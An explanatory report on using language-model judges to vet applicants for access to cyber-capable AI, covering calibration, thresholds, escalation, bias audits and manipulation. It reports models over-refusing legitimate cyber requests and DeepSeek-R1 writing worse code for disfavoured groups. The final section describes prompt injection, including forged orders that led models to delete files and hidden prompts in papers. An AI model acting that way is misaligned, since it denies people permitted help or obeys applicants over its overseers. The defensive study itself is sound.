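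The developer should also check that the judge can give low enough probabilities. A judge that answers in whole percentages can't give any value between 0% and 1%, so the prompt could instead ask how many of 100,000 such applicants would misuse the access. Software often has its own threshold for flagging a case. Husain and Saha (2026) warn in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that decision models by default flag a case only when its score reaches 0.50. A judge using this default would approve an applicant with a 40% chance of misuse.

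Changing the threshold may be easier than improving the probabilities. If Defense Access and close monitoring cut the possible damage from €50 million to €5 million, the threshold rises to about 1%, where a judge's errors matter less.

### Three thousand approvals without an incident

To confirm that a judge's approvals are safe enough, a developer has to count how many lead to misuse. If the true rate of misuse is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* approvals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, this chance has to be 5% or less, which requires about 3/*p* approvals. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 approvals with no misuse. If one applicant misuses the access, the requirement rises to about 4,700 approvals.

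The developer also has to know what all 3,000 approved applicants did with their access. If monitoring catches only half of the misuse, the developer needs 6,000 approvals with no detected case to reach the same conclusion. A developer that switches to a new judge model can rescore old applications but has outcomes only for those the old judge approved.

OpenAI wants to admit thousands of individual defenders, so it could eventually collect enough outcomes to check its lower tier against the 0.1% standard. A tier for testing power grids and interbank transfers will probably never have 3,000 organizations, so nobody will be able to show from outcomes alone that its approvals meet that standard.

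Artificial cases can partly test the model's probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) generates short memos from a process whose exact probabilities are known, because real data show what happened but not how likely it was. A developer could similarly write applications for an imaginary world in which, say, one in 2,000 firms with certain features misuses its access, and check whether the model's estimates for those firms are close to 0.05%. This would show whether the model can handle small probabilities, but not whether its estimates for real firms are accurate.

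### What stated confidence is worth

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) ran an early test on outcomes that nobody could determine from the information given. They gave 17 models ten facts about each of 160,000 people in a US census survey and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000.

The models ranked people well but gave poor probabilities. When Cruz and colleagues calculated scores from the probabilities GPT-4o mini assigned to answers "A" and "B", its AUROC was 0.85 and its calibration error was 0.24. When they asked it to state a number instead, the error fell to 0.05, while the AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.83. The same change barely helped the chatbot version of Llama 3 70B, whose error went from 0.27 to 0.25.

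These models are old, but the task resembles an access decision in one important way, because people with the same description can have different outcomes. The base rate is different, though, with more than a third of the people earning over $50,000, so even GPT-4o mini's good result is weak evidence that a model's probabilities can be trusted for events that happen once in a thousand cases.

Later studies have mostly asked models how confident they are in their own answers. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges were right much less often than their confidence implied. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in July 2026 on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.103, about the same as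 the one human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

More reasoning generally improved the scores, where lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort and about 0.12 at its two higher settings. Newer models were not always better, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

Some of the questions were practically impossible to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. For these, the models tended to give a probability of 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options. That is sensible in a quiz, but a judge model that has no information about an applicant should use the base rate. If it uses 25% or 50% instead, it will recommend refusing every applicant it can't find online. The prompt should therefore include the developer's best estimate of the base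 rate, even though that estimate will be rough.

A judge's confidence in its own assessment also differs from the probability of misuse. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) collected both outcome probabilities and confidence ratings for football matches. The probabilities of a win, draw or loss, averaged over seven model versions, broadly matched the results. The confidence ratings did not work as probabilities, but higher ratings did identify better forecasts. The result rated most likely occurred in 50% of the lowest-confidence forecasts and 73% of the highest-confidence ones. An access judge could likewise use its confidence to decide which cases need a second look, but the threshold formula should use only the probability of misuse.

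Outside checks may be a better guide than either. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared models' stated confidence in their chemistry answers with the share of claims in each answer that passed an external check. The calibration error was 0.139 for the stated confidence and 0.093 for the share that passed. For Ponte Velha, the equivalent would be the share of its claims that a registry, a certifying body or a client had confirmed. Such checks help catch honest mistakes and weak forgeries, but a real firm with bad intentions would pass all of them.

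### Guessing instead of abstaining

A model's probability is unreliable if the facts behind it are wrong, and some of the strongest models still make up facts. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports "hallucination rates" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question, not how often it is wrong overall. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second for factual knowledge on the same test.

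Other companies' models guess less. Martindale (2026) reports in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that benchmarks rank Google's model as the least likely to hallucinate. But a low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in the autumn, at 1%, and it could achieve that by declining to answer nearly every question.

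A judge model with web search would look up most facts instead of recalling them, so it should guess less often than these figures suggest. The risk of guessing is highest for applicants with little public information. If a search for one of Ponte Velha's testers finds nothing, a model that tends to guess may still report that he works there, or that he doesn't. The software should therefore reject any finding without a source.

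### Correcting the scores

A developer that has outcomes can correct a judge's scores without changing the judge. It collects old scores for which it knows what happened, fits a curve from score to observed frequency, and passes each new score through the curve. A common choice, *Platt scaling*, works on odds:

new odds = *k* × (old odds)ᵃ.

Suppose the curve shows that a judge's odds are always 20 times too high, so that *k* is 1/20 and *a* is 1. A score of 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1, becomes odds of 1 to 20, or 4.8%. A score of 10% becomes 0.55%. *Temperature scaling* is simpler and keeps *k* at 1. It can make extreme scores more moderate, but it leaves 50% unchanged, so it wouldn't fix a judge that overestimates everybody's risk.

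Neither Platt scaling nor temperature scaling improves the ranking, because applicants stay in the same order. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction learned on one task works on another. They had eight small models judge answers to questions in eight fields, including mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. Platt scaling fitted in one field made the probabilities in another field worse 34% of the time. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new field made them worse 9% of the time.

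Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labelled cases from it or assumptions about how the tasks are related. Two groups of applicants could submit identical applications, get identical scores and still misuse their access at different rates. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction developed for DNA customers will also work for penetration testers.

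Their encouraging result with 16 labels doesn't carry over to access requests either, because right and wrong answers were both common in their fields. If one applicant in 1,000 is a misuser, a sample of 16 has a 98% chance of containing none, which would leave the developer with no cases of misuse to fit the curve to.

Companies that run their own judge models can also estimate a judge's confidence from its internal activity. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to do this. The probe was better calibrated than the judge's stated confidence and needed about a tenth or less of the computing power of the methods it was compared with. Anthropic and OpenAI could use a probe on their own models, but an outside screening company that rents a model usually can't see its internal activity. The probe also needs labelled examples, so the shortage of known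 misusers remains a problem.

### Panels of models

Combining several models' scores averages out some individual errors. Tian and colleagues found that combining judges improved calibration. In *CRC-Screen*, Hasan (2026) screened proteins for toxicity using a panel of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.6 Plus and GLM 5.1. Each model scored the protein's hazard twice from a public description. Hasan averaged each model's two scores, dropped the highest and lowest of the five averages, and averaged the remaining three.

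Dropping the outlying score protects the panel from one erratic model, but it would sometimes discard the most useful score in an access decision. If four models accept the look-alike PathoSense as the real company and the fifth detects the wrong domain, the fifth model's high score would be dropped. This could easily happen, since eight of the ten configurations in the DNA customer study accepted the look-alike. A developer could keep the average for ordinary cases and escalate whenever any model gives a specific reason for alarm.

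Hasan's panel also replaces a failed answer with 50%. That does little harm when hazards make up a third of the sample, as they did here. But suppose two of the five models refuse to read an application about exploits and the other three give it 0.05%. The trimmed average is then about 17%, far above a threshold of 0.1%, so the applicant would fail because of the two refusals.

### A guarantee on missed cases

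Conformal risk control, the method that Hasan used to set the screen's threshold, doesn't need calibrated scores. It limits the share of hazards that a screen misses, in three steps:

1. Collect *n* known hazards that played no part in building the screen, and score them.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, α.
3. Raise the threshold for flagging a case as far as possible while keeping (misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) at or below α.

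With 55 known hazards and a 5% limit on the miss rate, the screen is allowed to miss one of them (2/56 is 3.6%) but not two (3/56 is 5.4%). Even with no misses, the lowest limit it can guarantee is 1/56, or about 1.8%. Guaranteeing 0.1% takes 999 known hazards.

The guarantee assumes that new hazards are *exchangeable* with the known ones, meaning roughly that they come from the same mixture of cases. Hasan tested what happens when this assumption fails. He took 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins, and in each of ten runs he held back one family of toxins, such as those of a group of vipers, to use as the new cases. The screen combined the panel's score with two measures of similarity to known toxins.

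The panel missed none of the 138 held-back toxins and raised one false alarm. But because each new family differed from the known ones, the guaranteed limit on the miss rate rose from 5% to between 24% and 49%. Those limits rest on a rough estimate of the difference, and Hasan acknowledges that this estimate is not a true upper bound. By the rule of three, 138 toxins without a miss are consistent with a miss rate as high as about 2%. The prompt also named some well-known toxins as examples, which may have helped the panel.

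The method does not limit false alarms. When Hasan used only similarity between protein sequences, the screen met its target by flagging every protein. An access judge could likewise meet a strict limit by refusing or escalating everyone.

The toxin screen assessed what someone might order, not the customer, so its results are weak evidence of how well a panel would judge applicants. The same method could work for applicants, and it might need fewer than 999 known misusers. A 0.1% miss rate is much stricter than a 0.1% chance that an approved applicant is a misuser. Suppose 1% of applicants would misuse the access and the judge misses a tenth of them. About 0.1% of approved applicants would then be misusers. Nine known misusers are enough to guarantee that 10% miss rate.

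The bigger obstacle is exchangeability, the assumption that new cases are statistically like past ones. A developer knows only about the misusers it caught, and the next one may have studied how they were caught. Hasan does not cover deliberate attempts to fool the screen, but an access programme has to expect them.

### Escalating uncertain cases

Since none of these corrections is fully reliable, the developer also needs a rule for when a person should take over. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, propose one for AI agents that ask to use tools inside a company. A judge model reads an agent's goal and lists the permissions it needs. It then works out a risk score from ratings that the company has given each tool, and estimates its own uncertainty. The system escalates the request to a security officer if

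risk > risk threshold **or** uncertainty > uncertainty threshold.

In one of the paper's two invented examples, an agent requests permission to isolate a hacked database, which involves changing a firewall. The risk is 9.5 out of 10 and the uncertainty is 0.75. Both exceed their thresholds, which are 8.0 and 0.6, so a person decides. In the other example, an agent requests permission to count new sales leads and post the total. The risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the agent gets permission automatically.

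Escalating on either condition is sensible, because a dangerous request needs human review even when the judge is sure about it. Taking the risk ratings from a list that people wrote also limits the damage a poor judge can do. An access programme could do the same by giving each tier a fixed rating and escalating every Red Team application.

The uncertainty threshold is weaker. It flags a request only if the judge reports high uncertainty, and a judge that had confused the fake PathoSense with the real one would have found plenty of reassuring evidence and might well report low risk and low uncertainty. Fleming and colleagues suggest estimating uncertainty by running the judge several times or comparing several judges, but they report no experiment and leave calibrating the estimate to future work.

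Escalation is most valuable when a person can find out something new. Suppose the judge thinks Ponte Velha's probability of misuse is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%. The average is about 1%, ten times the threshold in the €50 million example, so the developer should refuse if it has to decide at once. If a phone call to one of the hospitals could settle which figure is right, it would have an even chance of allowing an approval worth about €45,000, so the call is worth up to about €22,500.

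### Whether reviewers correct the model

All this assumes that the reviewer will disagree with the judge when the judge is wrong. There is little evidence on this for access requests or anything similar, but two results from other work suggest that people often defer. Expert analysts accepted 86% of the planted choices in the experiment that Zhang and Coston cite. The compliance experts rarely objected to GPT-4's legal classifications, though GPT-4 may often have been right.

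In the earlier base-rate example, a reviewer who always deferred to the judge's flags would turn away about 500 honest applicants to stop nine misusers. Fleming and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because there are too many. A fatigued reviewer who approved everyone the judge had flagged would be right 98% of the time but would let in all nine misusers.

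A developer can measure both problems by planting test applications among the escalated cases. Some should be fakes with a reassuring report from the judge, and others should be sound applications with an alarming one. Both groups need to be fairly large, because a reviewer who catches all of 30 planted fakes could still be missing as many as one in ten. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred would take about 300 fakes.

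## Judging organizations by their name, country or type

Suppose a developer gives its judge model two test applications that are identical except that one firm is based in Porto and the other in Lagos, and the Lagos firm gets a higher risk score. The judge may be *stereotyping*, which means giving an organization's name, country or type more weight than it deserves as evidence. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because belonging to a group can be some evidence of risk.

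Following an explicit rule isn't stereotyping either. A developer that refuses everyone on a sanctions list has made a policy decision, and the judge only has to apply it. Applicants can read and dispute that policy, but they can't do the same with a prejudice hidden in a score.

### Twice the risk means twice the odds

Suppose one class of applicants misuses access twice as often as another. At the low rates that matter here, its odds of misuse are also about twice as high. If two applicants differ only in class, the judge should double the odds for the one in the riskier class and raise them no further.

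If a judge scores risk from 0 to 10 and each point represents ten percentage points, a score of 2 means a 20% chance of misuse, or odds of 1 to 4. Doubling those odds gives 1 to 2, which is a 33% chance, or a score of 3.3. A judge that raises the score from 2 to 7 has raised the odds to 7 to 3, more than nine times the original odds. Before reading a real judge's scores this way, a developer would have to correct them against past outcomes.

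Even doubling a firm's risk score because of its class can be too much. Suppose misuse occurs at 0.3% of firms with weak logins and 0.1% of firms with strong ones. If 10% of firms in one class and 70% in another have weak logins, the overall misuse rates are 0.12% and 0.24%, so the second class is twice as risky. But once the judge knows how a particular firm's staff log in, the class adds no information about that firm's risk, and raising the score for it would count the login twice.

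Developers will rarely know the right ratio. A developer would need outcomes for about 23,500 approved applicants in each class to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misuse rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, at the usual 5% significance level. If its investigators watch one country's accounts more closely, they will also find more misuse there. A judge's assessments of groups will therefore come mostly from its training text.

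### How to run a name-swap test

In a *name-swap test*, researchers submit the same application under different organization names or countries and compare the scores. No one seems to have published such a test on requests for access to AI systems, but tests in other fields suggest how to run one.

1. Choose applications near the borderline. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had language models play a professor who receives requests for papers, data or a CV. In their pilot, every model approved every request whatever the country, so the answers couldn't reveal a preference.
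2. Swap everything that goes with the name, including the address, registration number, web domain and phone number. A Lagos firm with a Portuguese phone number looks like a forgery.
3. Keep the rest of the evidence identical. This means turning off web search or supplying a fixed set of search results.
4. Repeat each version. If scores typically vary by one point between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gap takes about 63 runs per version. It is better to spread these over many applications than to run one application 63 times, which would only show how the judge treats that one.
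5. Convert the gap into odds, compare it with whatever ratio the developer can justify, and count how many decisions changed.

The test also has to separate the effect of an organization's name from real knowledge about the organization, which it can do by using four versions of each application.

| Version | Compare it with | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| A real, well-known firm | An invented firm of the same country and type | What the judge knows or believes about that firm |
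| An invented firm in Portugal | An invented firm in Nigeria | The effect of the country |
| An invented penetration-testing firm | An invented hospital security team | The effect of the type |
| "Applicant 12", with no country | Any of the invented firms | The effect of hiding the name |

If the well-known firm scores better, the developer can add that firm's verified record, such as ten years of credited vulnerability reports, to the invented firm's file. Any remaining gap could come from other facts about the well-known firm that the file leaves out, such as a security breach, or from its fame. The developer can ask the judge to identify any such fact and then check it.

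Removing an organization's name doesn't always hide its identity. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the authors' names from ten scientific papers, but GPT-4o mini still correctly identified who wrote six of them. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts before they could start their test. A model judging an access request might similarly recognize a security firm from its services.

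### Countries

After their pilot, AlDahoul and colleagues made each model choose between two requesters, one from the Global North and one from the Global South. They paired 32 countries with 80 others and collected about 300,000 choices. The last column of the table gives an estimate of what each model would choose if the two countries had equal incomes.

| Model | Chose the Global South requester | At equal national income |
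|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 15% | 11–13% |

The three large models mostly favored people from poorer countries, and their explanations cited the requesters' lack of resources. The two small models favored the Global North regardless of income, and their explanations mentioned strong academic traditions and established networks. An applicant's country could therefore help or hurt its request, depending on which model the developer used.

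Claude refused to choose in 3.3% of cases, typically because deciding on nationality alone would be discrimination. It still had a strong preference in the remaining cases, so a judge's statement that it ignores nationality is poor evidence that it does. Listing the Global South requester first also multiplied the odds of its selection by 4.5 on average, which is a good reason to have a judge score applications one at a time.

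These requests were for harmless things, and the models were judging need rather than danger. A developer may want to count need as a benefit of approval, but it shouldn't lower the estimated chance of misuse. The models might also associate the same countries with very different things if the request were for exploit tools.

*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) studied how language models make immigration decisions and found that an applicant's nationality had little effect in its choice experiments. But when the researchers interviewed GPT-4, it suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need "additional scrutiny and security checks". An access judge could similarly give two firms equal scores but recommend extra checks for one of them, so a name-swap test should compare both scores and recommendations.

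### Prestigious names and familiar types

Howell and colleagues tested the effect of a university's prestige by attributing the same ten papers to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. They ran each combination of author, university and field 50 times for each of five prompts. When the university was less prestigious, GPT-4o mini rated the papers' quality 1.0% lower as editor and 0.6% lower as reviewer. As reviewer, it also recommended rejection 7.2% of the time rather than 6.7%, a difference that barely reached statistical significance.

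These effects are small and were found in one old, small model. But the papers had already appeared in a leading journal, and Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for papers closer to rejection.

They call the gap bias because the papers were identical, so the university's name added no information about the work. That reasoning doesn't fully apply to access requests. A judge of access has to predict what the applicant will do, and two organizations with identical paperwork may differ in how well they supervise their staff. Prestige could be legitimate evidence of that difference, but only as far as it predicts misuse.

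A model's beliefs about prestige may also be wrong. When Howell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano write CVs for the same invented authors, it gave them tenure far more often when their university was prestigious. Tenure is actually more common at institutions that do less research.

Models also associate some groups with bad behavior. In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024) had models play people of different backgrounds and rate how likely they were to do 106 unethical things, such as falsifying time records. On a scale from about 14 to 100, the model moonshot-v1 scored 38 as a politician and 16 as a teacher. It scored 48 as a junior-college graduate and 26 as a graduate of a top-ten university. Role-play encourages exaggeration, and a model might not apply these associations to a real applicant, but one that did would penalize Ponte Velha's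 testers for where they studied.

There is less evidence about companies. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tested models on résumés with matched qualifications and found that the models tended to favor candidates with positive or uncritical attitudes to AI. By analogy, an access judge might prefer a firm that praises AI to a research group that criticizes the developer, though the critics may be the people who would find the developer's mistakes.

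### Worse service for some groups

A model can treat groups differently without giving anyone a score. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. CrowdStrike, a security company, gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied only the description of who the code was for. It used 121 descriptions and ran each combination five times.

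When the request didn't describe the intended user, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable, compared with 16% for a Western open-source model, according to Lawfare. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) describes an earlier report of nearly twice as many flaws for some groups, but CrowdStrike's later account puts the increase at up to 50%.

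CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause. It thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely, and suggests that training the model to follow Communist Party values may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things. Another language model graded the code, and it was 91% accurate on a sample that a person had also graded.

DeepSeek-R1 was writing code here, but an access judge could fail in a similar way, by searching less thoroughly for evidence in favor of some groups. Its report would look normal, so an auditor should also compare how many sources the judge found for each group and how many of its findings were correct.

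The same may not be true of every Chinese model. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power from one party to another. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%, but the study detected no effect of the developer's country.

The type of user can also affect a model's decision. *CyberDualEval* (2026) gave five models 50 cyber tasks, with and without a sentence about the user's purpose, such as a penetration test for a client or work on a security team. Three models' responses changed little. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the share of legitimate requests it helped with fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, and its correct refusals fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%. Ponte Velha's description of itself as a penetration-testing firm could therefore make one judge more likely to approve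 its request and another less likely.

### Rules about jurisdiction and military clients

Some criteria openly refer to groups. For example, under its October grounds, Anthropic might turn away organizations that are exposed to compelled access or that primarily serve military, intelligence or police customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that since September 2025 the company has also refused service to firms majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, including those firms' operations abroad.

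The best argument for a jurisdiction rule is that a firm's good character doesn't remove the risk. Anthropic argues in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that authoritarian governments can legally compel firms under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these firms find it hard to resist wherever they operate. If so, the firm's country still matters after the judge has checked everything about the firm itself, unlike the class in the login example.

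The argument against an ownership cutoff is that it is crude. It excludes a firm with 51% Chinese ownership but not one with 49%, although both may face similar pressure. It also excludes defenders of hospitals and banks who would never receive a government demand.

Similar arguments apply to military and police clients. An agency may well repurpose an exploit that a contractor developed for testing, and secrecy would make it hard for the developer to find out. But armies and police forces also have networks to defend, and a contractor that only repairs those networks is doing the work the programme is meant to support.

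*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the questions of who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse people have if they are refused. Anthropic's list partly answered these questions, but the company has since removed it from the page.

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a judge model applies it correctly. Only one of Ponte Velha's five clients is a police force, so the October criterion wouldn't cover the firm. A judge that marked the firm down because of the word "police" would be stereotyping, even though it could cite a real rule. If software applies the rule separately, the prompt should also include an instruction to leave that factor out of the judge's score.

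### The directive of June 2026

The US government briefly used a much broader group criterion. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

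Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June the government allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported the end of the restrictions on 30 June.

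The directive had some basis in existing practice. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Lawfare considered this a plausible legal framework for the directive, although the government had not published its legal reasoning. Supporters could also argue that a foreign intelligence service would do far more damage than an ordinary criminal, which would justify refusing it access even when misuse is much less likely. And a government that believes a safeguard has just failed may not have time to vet people one by one.

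But "foreign" is a very weak signal of misuse. Suppose half of all applicants are foreign and 0.1% of all applicants would misuse the access. Even if every misuser were foreign, 99.8% of foreign applicants would be honest. In *Banned From the Future* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Abiri and Kochenov accept that the security risks are real but call citizenship a "spectacularly bad instrument" for managing them, since a malicious American can use the same tool. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, adds that sign-up forms don't ask for nationality, that users can easily disguise their location, and that nothing in the directive stopped an American from forwarding a model's output to a foreigner.

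When the government began approving customers individually in late June, Representative Lori Trahan also objected to the process, complaining, "No law. No process. No oversight." If applicants can't read a rule, it loses the main advantage that explicit rules have over a judge's hidden preferences.

Just Security proposes vetting the relevant lab employees based on their contacts and conduct. The amount of vetting would depend on how much harm the person's access could cause. US arms-export rules already don't bar access based on nationality alone, and they allow some transfers after a company has screened its employees for regular travel to certain countries, or continuing contacts or business ties there. However, the same rules set a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals.

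This approach comes closer to using evidence proportionately, and a developer could adapt it for outside applicants. But it would give a judge model more chances to stereotype. Almost every immigrant who calls family back home has continuing contact with people in a particular country, so the developer would have to specify which contacts matter and why.

### Hiding names, fixing criteria and auditing

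Howell and colleagues recommend removing names and affiliations before a model reads a submission. Software can enforce this reliably, whereas human reviewers often recognize an author anyway. Howell and colleagues are less confident in telling a model to be fair, and cite studies in which such instructions reduced bias only superficially or inconsistently.

Leaving out a name can itself affect a model's judgment. In one study, GPT-4o mini recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points more often when a paper had no named author, over three times the effect of a less prestigious university. A developer should therefore hide the names on all applications or none, and set its threshold using scores from applications treated the same way.

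A bigger problem is that hiding a name also hides a track record. A firm with ten years of credited vulnerability reports would look like a start-up, and nobody can verify an anonymous applicant. One solution is to split the work between two models. The first gets the name, checks the claims and lists its findings, such as "registered for 16 months, two certified testers, client reference confirmed by phone". The second scores that list without getting the name or country, and software applies any jurisdiction rule. This keeps the track record and hides most of the reputation, but no one appears to have tested it on access requests. It also can't correct findings that are already worse for some groups, such as those with few public records.

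Fixed criteria help by limiting what can affect the score. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* reduced its models' bias by separating a candidate's attitude to AI from the assessment of merit. An access judge could record an applicant's opinions and reputation separately and leave them out of the score. But a criterion can still stand in for an organization's name, country or type. For example, a point for "support from a leading university" rewards prestige. A point for "a named supervisor who reviews the logs" would be better, because that supervision might prevent misuse.

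Neither remedy removes the need for audits, and an audit's results depend heavily on which applications it tests. With a refusal threshold of 0.1%, a name that doubles the odds changes the decision only for applicants whose risk would otherwise be between about 0.05% and 0.1%. An audit that used only excellent applications, with risks well below that range, would find no changed decisions and miss the problem.

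The developer should give its human reviewers the same test. AlDahoul and colleagues based their study on a field experiment in which academics were less likely to send papers to people with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to people with German ones. The large models leaned towards poorer countries instead. Replacing human reviewers with a judge model could therefore reduce, increase or reverse a bias, and a developer that tests only the model won't know which.

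## Applications written to influence the model

A name-swap test changes only the applicant's name, but real applicants can revise the rest of the application until the judge model rates it favourably. They can do this in four main ways, each of which needs a different defence.

| What the applicant does | Invented example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| States a falsehood | Lists a hospital that was never a client | Ask the hospital |
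| Writes persuasively | Describes the patients it protects at length and its police client in half a line | Score specific facts instead of the overall impression |
| Has a language model write the application | Asks Claude to draft a form that Claude will judge | Check whether rewording alone changes the score |
| Plants instructions for the judge | Adds a line to a test report about how the judge should rate it | Give the judge no power to approve |

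An applicant can try to influence the model by stating falsehoods, using persuasion or planting instructions. Only planting instructions is *prompt injection*, which means putting text into material the model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Falsehoods and persuasion also work on people, but a human reviewer who found an order in an attachment would become suspicious instead of following it.

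No one seems to have published a test of how persuasion, machine drafting or prompt injection affects a language model's judgment of requests for access to AI systems. The evidence comes mainly from scientific peer review, hiring and shopping, where language models also read text whose authors want a particular result.

### Why a model can mistake an application for an order

A well-written program that checks registration numbers will look up whatever Ponte Velha types into the form and never follow it as an instruction. A language model lacks this separation because it receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's text as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The developer can mark where each part begins, but Leong (2026) points out in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* that a claim of authority inside the applicant's text is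 just more tokens, and the model can't verify the claim from the text alone.

To test injection, Leong put a forged order in the stored notes of agents, telling them to use their file-deletion tool. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time. However, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also deleted the files 36% and 62% of the time when the order claimed no special authority, so they were often acting on whatever the notes contained. With 50 other wordings, the average success rate across 29 models was between 1% and 20%, depending on which deletions Leong counted. An injection success rate therefore applies to the wordings and setup tested, and a developer can't assume that its own judge would have the same rate.

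Acelas and colleagues name three places where injected text could enter the screening of DNA customers: free-text fields, submitted documents and web pages that the model retrieves. Ponte Velha controls the text in all three, because it describes its work on the form, attaches a test report and runs the website that the judge will visit to check both. The website is the easiest to overlook because the judge fetches it to verify the application.

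*ResumeShield* (2026), which deals with hiring, treats every way of hiding text in a résumé as a means of delivering instructions to the model. The underlying weakness is that the model receives the candidate's text through the same channel as its instructions. Blocking one hiding technique does not remove that weakness.

### Hidden text in papers and résumés

The best-known real cases come from science. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that the journal Nature then found 18 such preprints, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries.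 People with reputations to lose have therefore tried this, though these small counts don't measure how common the practice was.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded that month. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls a hidden prompt misconduct if it is meant to get a favourable review from a model. ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use models for reviews, but it didn't accept that as an excuse. It compared authors who hide such prompts to someone who bribes a reviewer who isn't supposed to take bribes. It found a few cases among papers it had already accepted. With the conference about a week away, it reported the authors to its oversight committee but didn't reject the papers.

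A year later, conference organizers were using hidden instructions themselves. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML 2026 hid instructions in every submission so that a review written by a model would include telltale phrases. In tests before the deadline, most of the leading models complied more than 80% of the time. ICML caught 506 reviewers who had used models after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers connected with them. The tests show that models will act on text a human reader can't see, but because the hidden request was harmless, they don't show that such text would change a model's verdict.

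NeurIPS, another large AI conference, did the same in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, initially rejected a paper because he wrongly thought its authors had planted the text. He withdrew the flag after finding hidden prompts in a second paper. An access programme could make the same mistake. Ponte Velha might attach a hospital's report without knowing everything the file contains, so hidden text should lead to escalation rather than automatic refusal.

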